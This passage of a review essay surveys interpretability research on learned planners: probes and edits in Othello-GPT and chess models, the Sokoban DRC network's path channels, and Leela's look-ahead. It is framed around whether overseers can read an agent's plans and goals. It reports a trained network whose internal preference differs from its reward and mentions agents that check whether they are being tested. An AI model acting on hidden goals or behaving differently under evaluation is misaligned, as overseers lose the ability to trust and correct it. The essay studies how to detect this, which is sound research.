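One reply they discuss is that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, so it doesn't matter if several explanations do both. That seems right for inputs people have tested, but overseers mostly need explanations for new inputs, where the rival explanations may predict different behaviour.

### Maps that can find any algorithm

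Méloux and colleagues hope that a fuller use of causal abstraction would help. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers this theory as a common language for interpretability and a safeguard against plausible but untested explanations. The theory requires a map between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations, such that interventions on matching parts have matching effects. The result depends on which maps researchers may use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, researchers can map any network to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted.

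The grid gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a network has memorised the first move that breadth-first search would make for each of the 462 pairs of agent cell and goal cell, and that one layer's activations differ for every pair. A researcher runs the search on all the pairs and writes a list that matches each set of activations to a full route. This list is a map, and it passes patching tests, because swapping in another pair's activations makes the network take the first move of that pair's route. The network does no planning, but the researcher appears to have found planned routes in it, because the researcher's own search put them in the list. The list would fail on a new wall layout, but a more powerful map that decoded the walls from the activations and ran the search itself would still work.

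Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which read each variable from weighted sums of activations. A weighted sum can't search for a route, so if it gives correct routes on new layouts, the network must have done most of the computation needed to find them. But this method assumes that networks encode information linearly. In the XOR network above, *h*₁ equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 or 2 otherwise, so its value determines the answer. No single cut-off on *h*₁ separates 1 from both 0 and 2, however, so a linear map from that neuron would miss it.

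Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow in exchange for accuracy, which is the dilemma in their title. In practice, success with a simple map is informative, but failure may only mean that the network uses a different encoding. This is awkward for an overseer who wants to rule out a second goal, because the evidence would mostly be failures to find one.

### Predicting an agent without running it

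Even a correct and unique reading might not save any work. The forum post *The limited upside of interpretability* bases this objection on computational irreducibility. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without simulating every day in between, but the only way to learn the later state of an irreducible system is to let it run. The post argues, by analogy with ecosystems and brains, that a large trained agent in a complex environment is probably irreducible. The most efficient way to predict its behaviour would then be to run it in that exact environment. Simplified models could still make reliable predictions, but only limited ones.

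This is a plausibility argument, not a proof about trained networks, and commenters questioned how much follows from it. One pointed out that people can't predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but can predict that it will win. Overseers mostly want coarse facts like this, such as whether an agent checks if it is in a test. Another commenter objected that the same argument would imply people can't predict each other without simulating a brain, when they do so quite well from goals and habits. The post's author agreed, but doubted that intentions inferred from internal data would remain a reliable guide in new environments.

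A third commenter suggested that separate parts would help, because people could study the planner and the value function and ignore most of the world model's details. The author accepted this too, but guessed that a design simple enough to be predictable in new environments would be too simple for general intelligence.

The irreducibility argument is most convincing against predicting an agent's exact action in every situation with less computation than it takes to produce the action. A modular planner doesn't make this possible either. To learn its route through a new arrangement of walls, a person has to run the search or do equivalent work. The planner's advantage is that the person can read the route before the agent moves. Reading a plan from a network's activations would also require running the network, but it wouldn't require letting the agent act. Irreducibility doesn't rule this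 out, although the plan's consequences in a complicated world may still surprise the person who read it.

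## World models decoded from activations

If the theorem about capable agents applies to a network, its activations must contain information about the environment. Researchers have looked for this information mostly in networks trained on board games, because a short program can work out the true position after every move and check a probe's answers. Probes have often recovered the position. That may not be enough to replace a separate world model, because a planner also has to know what each action would do.

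### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, was given each game as a list of squares and had to predict a legal next move without being given the board or the rules. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because when one of the four possible opening moves was chosen and every game that began with it was left out of training, the error rate was still 0.02%.

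The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, they picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones as errors. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when the activations weren't edited. The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Training can't have included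 any of those positions, so these results are good evidence that the network computes its moves from the board it represents.

Editing one layer was not enough, however. In an example Li and colleagues describe, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, so they had to repeat the edit at each later layer.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. Othello-GPT instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn, and a weighted sum can't compute this combination, just as it can't compute XOR. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, against about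 75% for linear black-and-white probes and 61.8% for guessing each square's most common content at that point in the game. Edits also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations left 0.10 errors per board, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02.

These baselines may be too easy to beat, since a probe can label many squares correctly using only who placed each disc. Garg (2026) built a tougher one in *How High Is 0.6?* from classifiers that use who placed each disc but ignore flips. They correctly label 80% of squares as black, white or empty. The linear black-and-white probe reaches only 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. The Othello result still holds for the linear "mine" and "yours" probe, which reaches 99% and closes 92% of the gap between its own baseline and perfect accuracy.

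### Chess and mazes

Linear probes worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had seen too few games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games written as text. Linear probes on the larger network identified each square's contents from 13 possibilities with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

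Karvonen then found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, without changing the input text. After this edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, mostly because the network kept moving the deleted piece. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct, which would not happen in a program that stored the board as a list of squares.

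Karvonen found that the network also estimates how strong the players are and that this estimate affects its moves, so decoding only the board would miss part of what determines them. Adding a "high skill" direction to the network's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

Networks that solve mazes have proved harder to edit than to read. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that earlier work had struggled to edit a network's internal maze through features found with linear probes. The paper instead uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Comparing mazes with and without a given connection did not isolate the right features, because changing a connection can also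 change the route. Decision trees trained to predict each connection picked out the relevant features better. This mixing of map and route could affect any attempt to edit a planner's map, since a direction in the activations that seems to represent a wall may partly represent the detour around it.

### A board assembled from local rules

Othello-GPT has to rebuild the board from the list of moves at every turn, whereas an ordinary Othello program stores the board and updates it after each move. Othello-GPT can't do that because each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers computed, even for previous moves. By the time the network has completed the board after move 29, it has already finished most of its work on the board after move 30. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight.

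The Othello network seems to work out the board state with many small rules. Researchers who traced the computation in 2024 found a neuron that applies one of them: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. The rule doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, arrangements that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the network had learned many independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm running alongside them.

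A network can use local rules and also have a real internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to search for neurons that follow such rules, and still describes the network as updating a board and then using it to predict moves. But if the heuristic account is right, the rule that trapped discs flip is spread over many neurons, so a person could not read or change it in any single place.

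The network may also choose some moves without using its complete internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layers at which the board and the legal moves first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became correct first, more often towards the end, when the board is nearly full and simple cues may be enough. Editing the internal board in the second half of a game still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors per board compared with 1.988 without the edit. The internal board therefore affects late moves, probably alongside other information.

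### Good predictions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that valid next moves are weak evidence that a model has a coherent world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random without any information about the board still suggests a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

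Their tests examine steps further ahead. The compression test checks whether a network treats two histories as equivalent when they lead to the same state. Suppose a network has learned to continue routes on the 5 by 5 grid, where a move into a wall is invalid.

1. The tester picks two routes from S that end in the same cell. "Up, left" and "left, up" both end at column 1, row 4.
2. The tester finds which continuations the network accepts after each route, meaning that it gives every move in them more than some small probability.
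3. The tester looks for continuations that the network accepts after one route but not the other. For example, it might accept "up, right, right" after "up, left", but reject the last "right" after "left, up".
4. Any such difference is an error, because the same moves are possible from the same cell. The pair passes only if there are none.

In this example, the network would look consistent to anyone who checked only the first two moves. A companion test for distinction uses routes that end in different cells and checks whether the network recognises the continuations that are possible from one cell but not the other.

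Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks chose valid turns nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the current location. But they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed street maps from the networks' outputs, the maps included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers over other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers added detours.

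Othello-GPT did better. The version trained on random games passed the tests, but the one trained on championship games failed. The original probes had already shown a difference between the two, and their lowest error rate on the championship version was 9.4%.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict orbits well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational force on a planet. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed with the set of solar systems tested.

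For Othello, the researchers first give every board a random label of 0 or 1. They then train the network further on a few examples and see how it labels the rest. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two move lists that lead to the same board, and should usually distinguish between different boards. Othello networks instead tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next.

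This is harder to reconcile with the probe results, but both could be true. The board may be easy to read in the middle layers, while the last layers, which further training can most easily build on, mainly represent the legal moves. The error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes rose from 1.7% to 4.6% at the final layer, which is weak support for this explanation. In any case, the result suggests that even if people can decode the board, the network won't necessarily reuse it for a new goal, as a planner would need to.

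### What the replications have settled

Later work has mostly confirmed that networks trained on Othello moves represent the board internally. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) recovered the board with a linear probe even from a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also found support for an internal board.

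In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules, so that the same moves could lead to different boards. The networks used much the same internal representation for both games, and directions found with a probe for one game could edit the network's representation of the other's board almost as well as its own. The paper uses "world model" to mean a representation from which someone can reconstruct the current state. It distinguishes this from an explicit model of the results of actions, which is the kind a modular planner has.

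This distinction removes part of the disagreement. There is strong evidence, at least in networks trained on millions of random games, that an internal board representation influences the predicted moves. The remaining dispute is about what else this implies. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Andrew Ng's argument, based on Othello-GPT, that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. It accepts that the edits show the board representation plays a role in prediction, but argues that calling this a world model doesn't establish broader understanding.

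### Asking, predicting and correcting

Decoded boards come closest to replacing an explicit component when a person only wants to know the current state. Probes for Othello and chess classify more than 99% of squares correctly. But someone has to train a probe on positions where the answer is known and guess the right categories, as the earlier attempt to decode squares as black or white showed. The developer of a modular planner can print the state without doing either.

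A world state that an agent writes out explicitly can still be false. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had language-model agents keep a written record of the world while they worked through puzzles, and compared it with the true state at every step. In 71–78% of failed runs near the difficulty level where success collapsed, depending on the task and model, the record became badly wrong before the agent took its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. Detecting the error required access to the true state, but no probe.

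Finding out what a hypothetical move would do is harder with a trained network than with the grid planner, where a person can look up a cell and a move in the table. With Othello-GPT, the nearest equivalent is to add the move to the list of moves played, run the network again and probe the new board. This should work for ordinary legal games, but it needs a list of moves that leads to the starting position. For a board without such a list, a person would have to edit the activations first. The editing experiments checked which moves the network predicted after an edit, but not whether the edited board would carry over correctly to the following turn. It probably wouldn't without further edits, because the network rebuilds the board from the original moves.

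Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, which is the closest these studies come to finding knowledge of transitions. At its best layer, the probe scored about 97% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flips and false alarms. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc also changed the predicted moves, leaving 0.486 errors per board, compared with 1.686 without the edit. So the network represents the effect of a move that has been made, which is different from a rule that a person could query with any board and any move.

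An explicit component has the clearest advantage when a false rule needs correcting. Suppose an Othello program has a bug and flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. A programmer can fix the function that does the flipping, and every later prediction will follow the correct rule. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of games from standard Othello and from a variant whose rule is to flip only those two discs. When a move list was possible in both games, the network gave some probability to next moves that were legal in only one of them, and 48% of that probability went to standard Othello's moves. Steering a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers could reduce this share to 1% but could raise it only to 68%. In a related test, steering at the fifth layer made the network favour the variant's moves while hardly changing how accurately its activations represented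 the variant's board.

The network had also learned both rules in training, so steering only had to select one. When Chawla and colleagues paired standard Othello with a very different game, the network mostly stopped representing the second game's board on longer move lists that fitted both games. A probe for that board was right on about 67% of squares, and steering raised this only to 77%. Adding a rule that a network never learned would presumably be even harder. Finding an error also doesn't show how to fix it. Researchers could reconstruct false streets from the Manhattan networks' outputs, but could not tell from these which weights to change.

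## Reverse engineering a network that plans in Sokoban

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves without trying to win, so its internal board can't show whether a trained network can hold a plan of its own. The most detailed evidence on that question comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have read its planned route from its activations and identified the specific weights behind much of the computation that produces it.

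In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of floor and walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels in these studies are 10 by 10 squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. During training, the agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step.

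### A network that does better when it waits

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Their design is the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Most later work examines DRC(3,3), a version that has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has a memory of 32 channels that carries over from one move to the next. Each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers in the 3 by 3 patch around it with a summary of the whole board. The layer applies small blocks of weights, called kernels, to the patch, and it uses the same kernels at every square.

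The network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. In the same set-up, an agent with a built-in module for simulating future moves solved 84%, and two networks with structures modelled on planning algorithms solved 56% and 57%. When Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A network that merely stored a good move for each position would gain nothing from seeing the same position again. But this evidence comes only from behaviour, and Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by what an agent does rather than by its mechanism.

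In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of the network with 1.29 million parameters. They found that the agent often delays without being forced to, sometimes by walking in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step lowers its score. Making it stand still for six steps first removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that the agent circles to get more time to compute. The wait also let the agent solve some levels that it otherwise failed. On those levels, without the wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The researchers released the network because, according to *Pacing outside the box*, there were plenty of ideas for studying learned planners but no clear-cut example to study.

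### Reading the route with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside their own DRC(3,3) network. They gave every square two labels, the direction from which the agent next stepped onto it and the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off it. Either label could also be "never". Linear probes given only a layer's 32 numbers for a square predicted both labels far better than similar probes given the board itself.

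The predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The paths grow over the first few steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, a direct path appears first and a longer one replaces it when the direct one is blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search, though their evidence is a set of examples.

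Bush and colleagues have stronger evidence that the plan affects what the agent does. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route. At the square where the long route begins, they added the direction for that route's first step. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels about walking and 80.6% of levels about pushing a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. However, they had to repeat the "never" edit at every step, so they were holding the network to a plan rather than changing it once and letting the network continue.

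Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on harder levels. Their probe for boxes predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. When they used it to edit a single push, the box went in the intended direction only 49.3% of the time. The agent tended not to follow edits that would trap a box, so they calculated a best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. By that measure the box probe scored 82.5%. The probe for the agent's movements scored 20.7% in the best case and 7.1% on average.

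If the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually found and followed a better one. A modular planner that searched again before every move would do the same if someone changed its route but not its goal. An overseer who can edit only the plan therefore has to keep editing it.

### A map of future pushes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the network from the 2024 study and inspected all 96 channels by hand. Many of the channels are maps of future moves, so the team could read the plan without probes. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. The maps need some correction, because many are offset from the board by a square or two and some mark moves with negative values.

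| Group | Channels | What the channels represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will walk in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, marked at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, copied to every square |
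| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some of these cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later steps. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. If the first box has to go right and the second down, the long-term "down" channel can store the second push while the short-term "right" channel blocks the short-term "down" channel. Once the first push is over, the block ends and the second push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

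To test whether these channels carry the plan, the researchers erased the channels' memory before each update and let the network recompute their values from the current board and the other channels. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Part of the difference comes from the number of channels, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

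They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and counted how often some alternative action resulted.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier box probe | 82.5% |
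| Earlier agent probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, since those channels hold only the next move and changing them is close to changing the action directly. The agent movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was. Taufeeque and colleagues think the channels beat the probes because a probe also gives weight to channels that are merely correlated with the plan, but the gain for boxes is small. All these scores count any alternative action as a success, so they aren't comparable with the 49.3% average from 2024.

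### How the network extends a path

Because single channels hold the plan, the researchers could see how the network builds it from the weights between channels. A simplified case shows the main steps. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty corridor and the target is in column 7. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The numbers below are idealised values of a "box right" channel.

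```
column             1  2  3  4  5  6  7
level              .  B  .  .  .  .  T
start              0  1  0  0  0  1  0
after one update   0  1  1  0  1  1  0
after two updates  0  1  1  1  1  1  0
```

The network builds the path from both ends. Its first part turns the picture of the board into activations, and the weights there put positive values near boxes and next to targets. These values start two pieces of the path, which plan extension kernels then lengthen. A forward kernel copies part of each square's value to the square on its right, so the piece that began at the box grows to the right. A backward kernel does the same in the other direction, so the piece that began at the target grows towards the box, and the two pieces meet in column 4.

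Other kernels turn a path by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "box right" to "box down". Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight. The kernels would also extend the path past its ends, into columns 1 and 7, but the network cancels the excess with negative values at the target and beside the box, and it gives walls negative values too.

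The agent has to stand on the opposite side of the box from the direction of the push, so the network has to convert the completed box path into a path for the agent. Another kernel copies "box down" values into an "agent down" channel, shifted one square up. The agent channels add the walk to the box, and the next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square. After the move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the path that the agent has completed.

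The extension kernels contain part of a transition model, because they encode how each move changes a position. The grid planner stores this information in 88 table entries, while the Sokoban network applies the same few weights at every square and represents walls separately as negative values. The kernels also perform part of the search. Unlike breadth-first search, the network updates every square at once and marks the route with high values.

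### Pruning and choosing

The same kernels let the network abandon a bad path. If column 5 of the corridor held a wall, the network would put a negative value there and the backward kernel would pass it to column 4, then column 3, weakening the path all the way to the box. Taufeeque and colleagues describe an example on a 20 by 20 level. A path growing backwards from the target went straight at a junction, turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values travelled back along the path to the junction, where the other branch became active and eventually led to the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network tried to connect its path straight through the wall.

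They repeated this test on many cases from 512 levels in which part of a path beside a negative value had suddenly lost more than half its strength. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. So negative values account for most of these losses in distant plans and about half in near ones. The researchers suggest that other mechanisms, including the one that chooses between routes, account for some of the rest.

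In that mechanism, the short-term channels for different directions compete at each square by subtracting from one another, so the strongest suppresses the others. On a level where "down then right" and "right then down" were equally good, both routes were visible at first, but the slightly stronger one won within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

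This result changes an earlier conclusion. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had found no sign of simultaneous plans and no representation of a plan's value. The new result, a year later, shows that the same network does form two plans simultaneously and has a mechanism for choosing between them. An auditor who relied on the probes would have missed both, even though the network was small and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

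The network seems to choose whichever path connects to the target first and most strongly, which doesn't quite match its training, where every step lost points. It still usually takes short routes in normal play, because each update extends a path by only a square or so, and the shorter path usually connects first. In one experiment, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

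Taufeeque and colleagues regard the path values as a kind of learned value function, and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on how strictly one defines a goal. Either way, the experiment showed that the network's actual preference differs from the reward in a way that ordinary play would rarely reveal. The researchers found this difference because they already understood the mechanism well enough to construct a starting state that would expose it.

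### How far the account passes the five tests

The account is strongest in locating the plan and showing that it drives behaviour, but it locates only part of the world model. The extension kernels cover movement and the negative values cover obstacles, though nobody has shown how the network represents every rule, such as when a box becomes permanently stuck.

The goal of getting boxes onto targets is harder to locate because it is spread over two sets of weights. Weights in the first part of the network make positive values start at targets, and other weights stop paths at targets. Taufeeque and colleagues edit actions, routes and path lengths, but don't give the agent a new kind of goal. They hope their work will encourage efforts to identify a model's goal. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier project from the same line of research, studied a network that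 could connect any two points in a maze, but described the network's range of possible goals as "very limited". Other researchers have tried changing goals inside maze-solving agents.

The account is far from showing that the parts of the network it leaves out don't matter. The researchers call their work partial, and 21 of the 96 channels have no label. They think these channels are not very useful, but the 10.5% drop comes from erasing them together with 16 labelled ones. To simplify the analysis, they also left out one of the two kinds of memory in each layer, although replacing it with its average at the start of every step reduced performance by about 21%.

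Some behaviour also remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and returns to the first, and the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. These gaps matter more to an overseer than you would guess from the percentages, because they concern which part of the task the agent does next.

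The most impressive edit changes the network's weights rather than its activations. On boards much larger than those used in training, the values along a path fade before its two ends meet. The researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2, which they call weight steering. The network could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15, and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the junction, which it had solved only at 20 by 20 before. The main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4, with chaotic values elsewhere on the board. The network's output stage also can't accept larger boards, so they replaced it with a probe that had matched the output stage's choice of move 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. The edit is good evidence that they understand why long paths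 fail, but it is delicate. The grid planner can handle a larger board with a larger table and the same search.

The account should also hold for new inputs better than most accounts do, because it describes weights that the network uses on every board. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, and found the competition between directions in most of them. They compared channels and average weights in these networks, but did not repeat the ablations or edits. The averages are also closer to the ideal pattern than most individual kernels, which differ from it somewhat, often by a shift or an extra square or two.

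The competition between directions appeared after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, and its pattern then stayed the same while the weights grew stronger. A description of it from early in training would therefore still have been correct at the end. But all of that training used the same game and reward, so it doesn't show whether the account would still hold after training on a new task.

### Why this network was readable

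The network's small size made it easier to reverse engineer. It has 96 channels, so people could look at every one. In their slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare its 1.28 million parameters with the 124 million of GPT-2 small, which is itself tiny by the standards of current language models.

The layout of the memory probably mattered more. Each number belongs to a square of the board, so the researchers only had to work out what it represented about that square. The network uses the same kernels everywhere, so one explanation covered the whole board, whereas the local rules in Othello-GPT had to be found square by square. The layout also seems to help the network plan. When Guez and colleagues replaced the board-shaped memory with a flat list of numbers, the network solved only 74% of levels, and a smaller network with a flat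 memory gained nothing from extra time.

The researchers also knew that any plan in Sokoban consists of moves in four directions, so they could list in advance almost everything a channel might represent, then check each guess against what the agent did later. They already had years of behavioural evidence that the agent formed plans. Even so, they don't assume their account applies to other networks playing the same game, and they warn that a transformer might learn a different algorithm. In the 2024 study, a network without a memory between moves had shown some signs of a plan, but not the full set of results.

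A language model lacks most of these conditions. Its activations are attached to words in a text, and a plan to win over a customer or fix a program doesn't correspond to squares on a board. Nobody can list all the actions it might be planning, and its later actions may not show whether a reading of its plan was right. Taufeeque and colleagues note that studies of language models have mostly explained simpler algorithms than the one in their Sokoban network, and that the explanations in the most extensive study hold only for particular prompts.

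Automation could remove some of the labour, and they suggest in their slides using the Sokoban network as a test case for it. Their own automatic method labelled each channel by how well it predicted future moves. For box and agent channels, its labels agreed only moderately with those assigned by people (an F1 score of 73.7%). The method also depended on a list of possible moves, and no one could write such a list for a language model.

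The network is end-to-end in that nobody programmed a planning method into it, but its designers gave its memory the shape of the board. They did this for performance, but it also gave later researchers a little of the benefit of separate parts, because they had a fixed place to look for each piece of information.

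## Chess networks that find the right move and play another

In the Sokoban network, the plan that researchers read usually matched what the agent did next. The clearest case of a mismatch between plan and action is a chess network. Researchers have found look-ahead inside it, and also thousands of positions where the look-ahead seems to find the right move but the network plays another.

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. The full engine is partly modular, with a hand-written search that explores sequences of moves and a trained network that guides it. The network has two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy without the search. The policy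 still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with one pass through the network per position, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

Leela is also a good test because its developers trained it to play well, not to demonstrate planning. Chess puzzles come with the best line of play, so researchers know which future moves to look for. They also know where to look, because the network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and scores a move using only those for the squares where the piece starts and lands.

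### Look-ahead in puzzles the network solves

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose best lines had at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They discarded puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough. They also discarded puzzles that the stronger network failed to solve, since they had no reason to expect the best line inside it. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

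If the network looks ahead to the rook move, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move before any piece goes there. To test this, the researchers altered a copy of each position slightly, in a way that greatly affected the strong network's answer but hardly affected the weak one's. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

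Attention heads, the components that copy information between squares, seem to carry this information back to the first move. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often copies from the third move's landing square to the first move's. It has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight linking those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

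The researchers also trained a two-step probe. It first predicts where the third move will land by comparing the activations at the first move's landing square with those at every other square. It then uses that square to predict where the piece will come from. The probe predicted the third move's landing square correctly 92% of the time at the best layer, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

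*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also reports traces of the fifth and seventh moves. Probes for the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move, had low accuracy but still did better than probes on an untrained network. Cruz also studied positions where the network gave about half its probability to each of two first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which suggests that the network compares the two lines. Cruz accepts that these results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. L12H12 also carried information along the best line in some puzzles where the network chose a different move.

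### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles the network solved, so their results couldn't show how often it looks ahead correctly and still plays another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for such cases in the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised).

Sandmann and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find which move the network would choose if it stopped early. Each layer adds its results to a running set of activations, and the last part of the network, the policy head, turns the final set into move probabilities. The logit lens gives the policy head the activations from an earlier layer instead. Leela also rescales the activations after each addition, so the researchers kept the later rescaling steps but set everything the later layers would add to zero.

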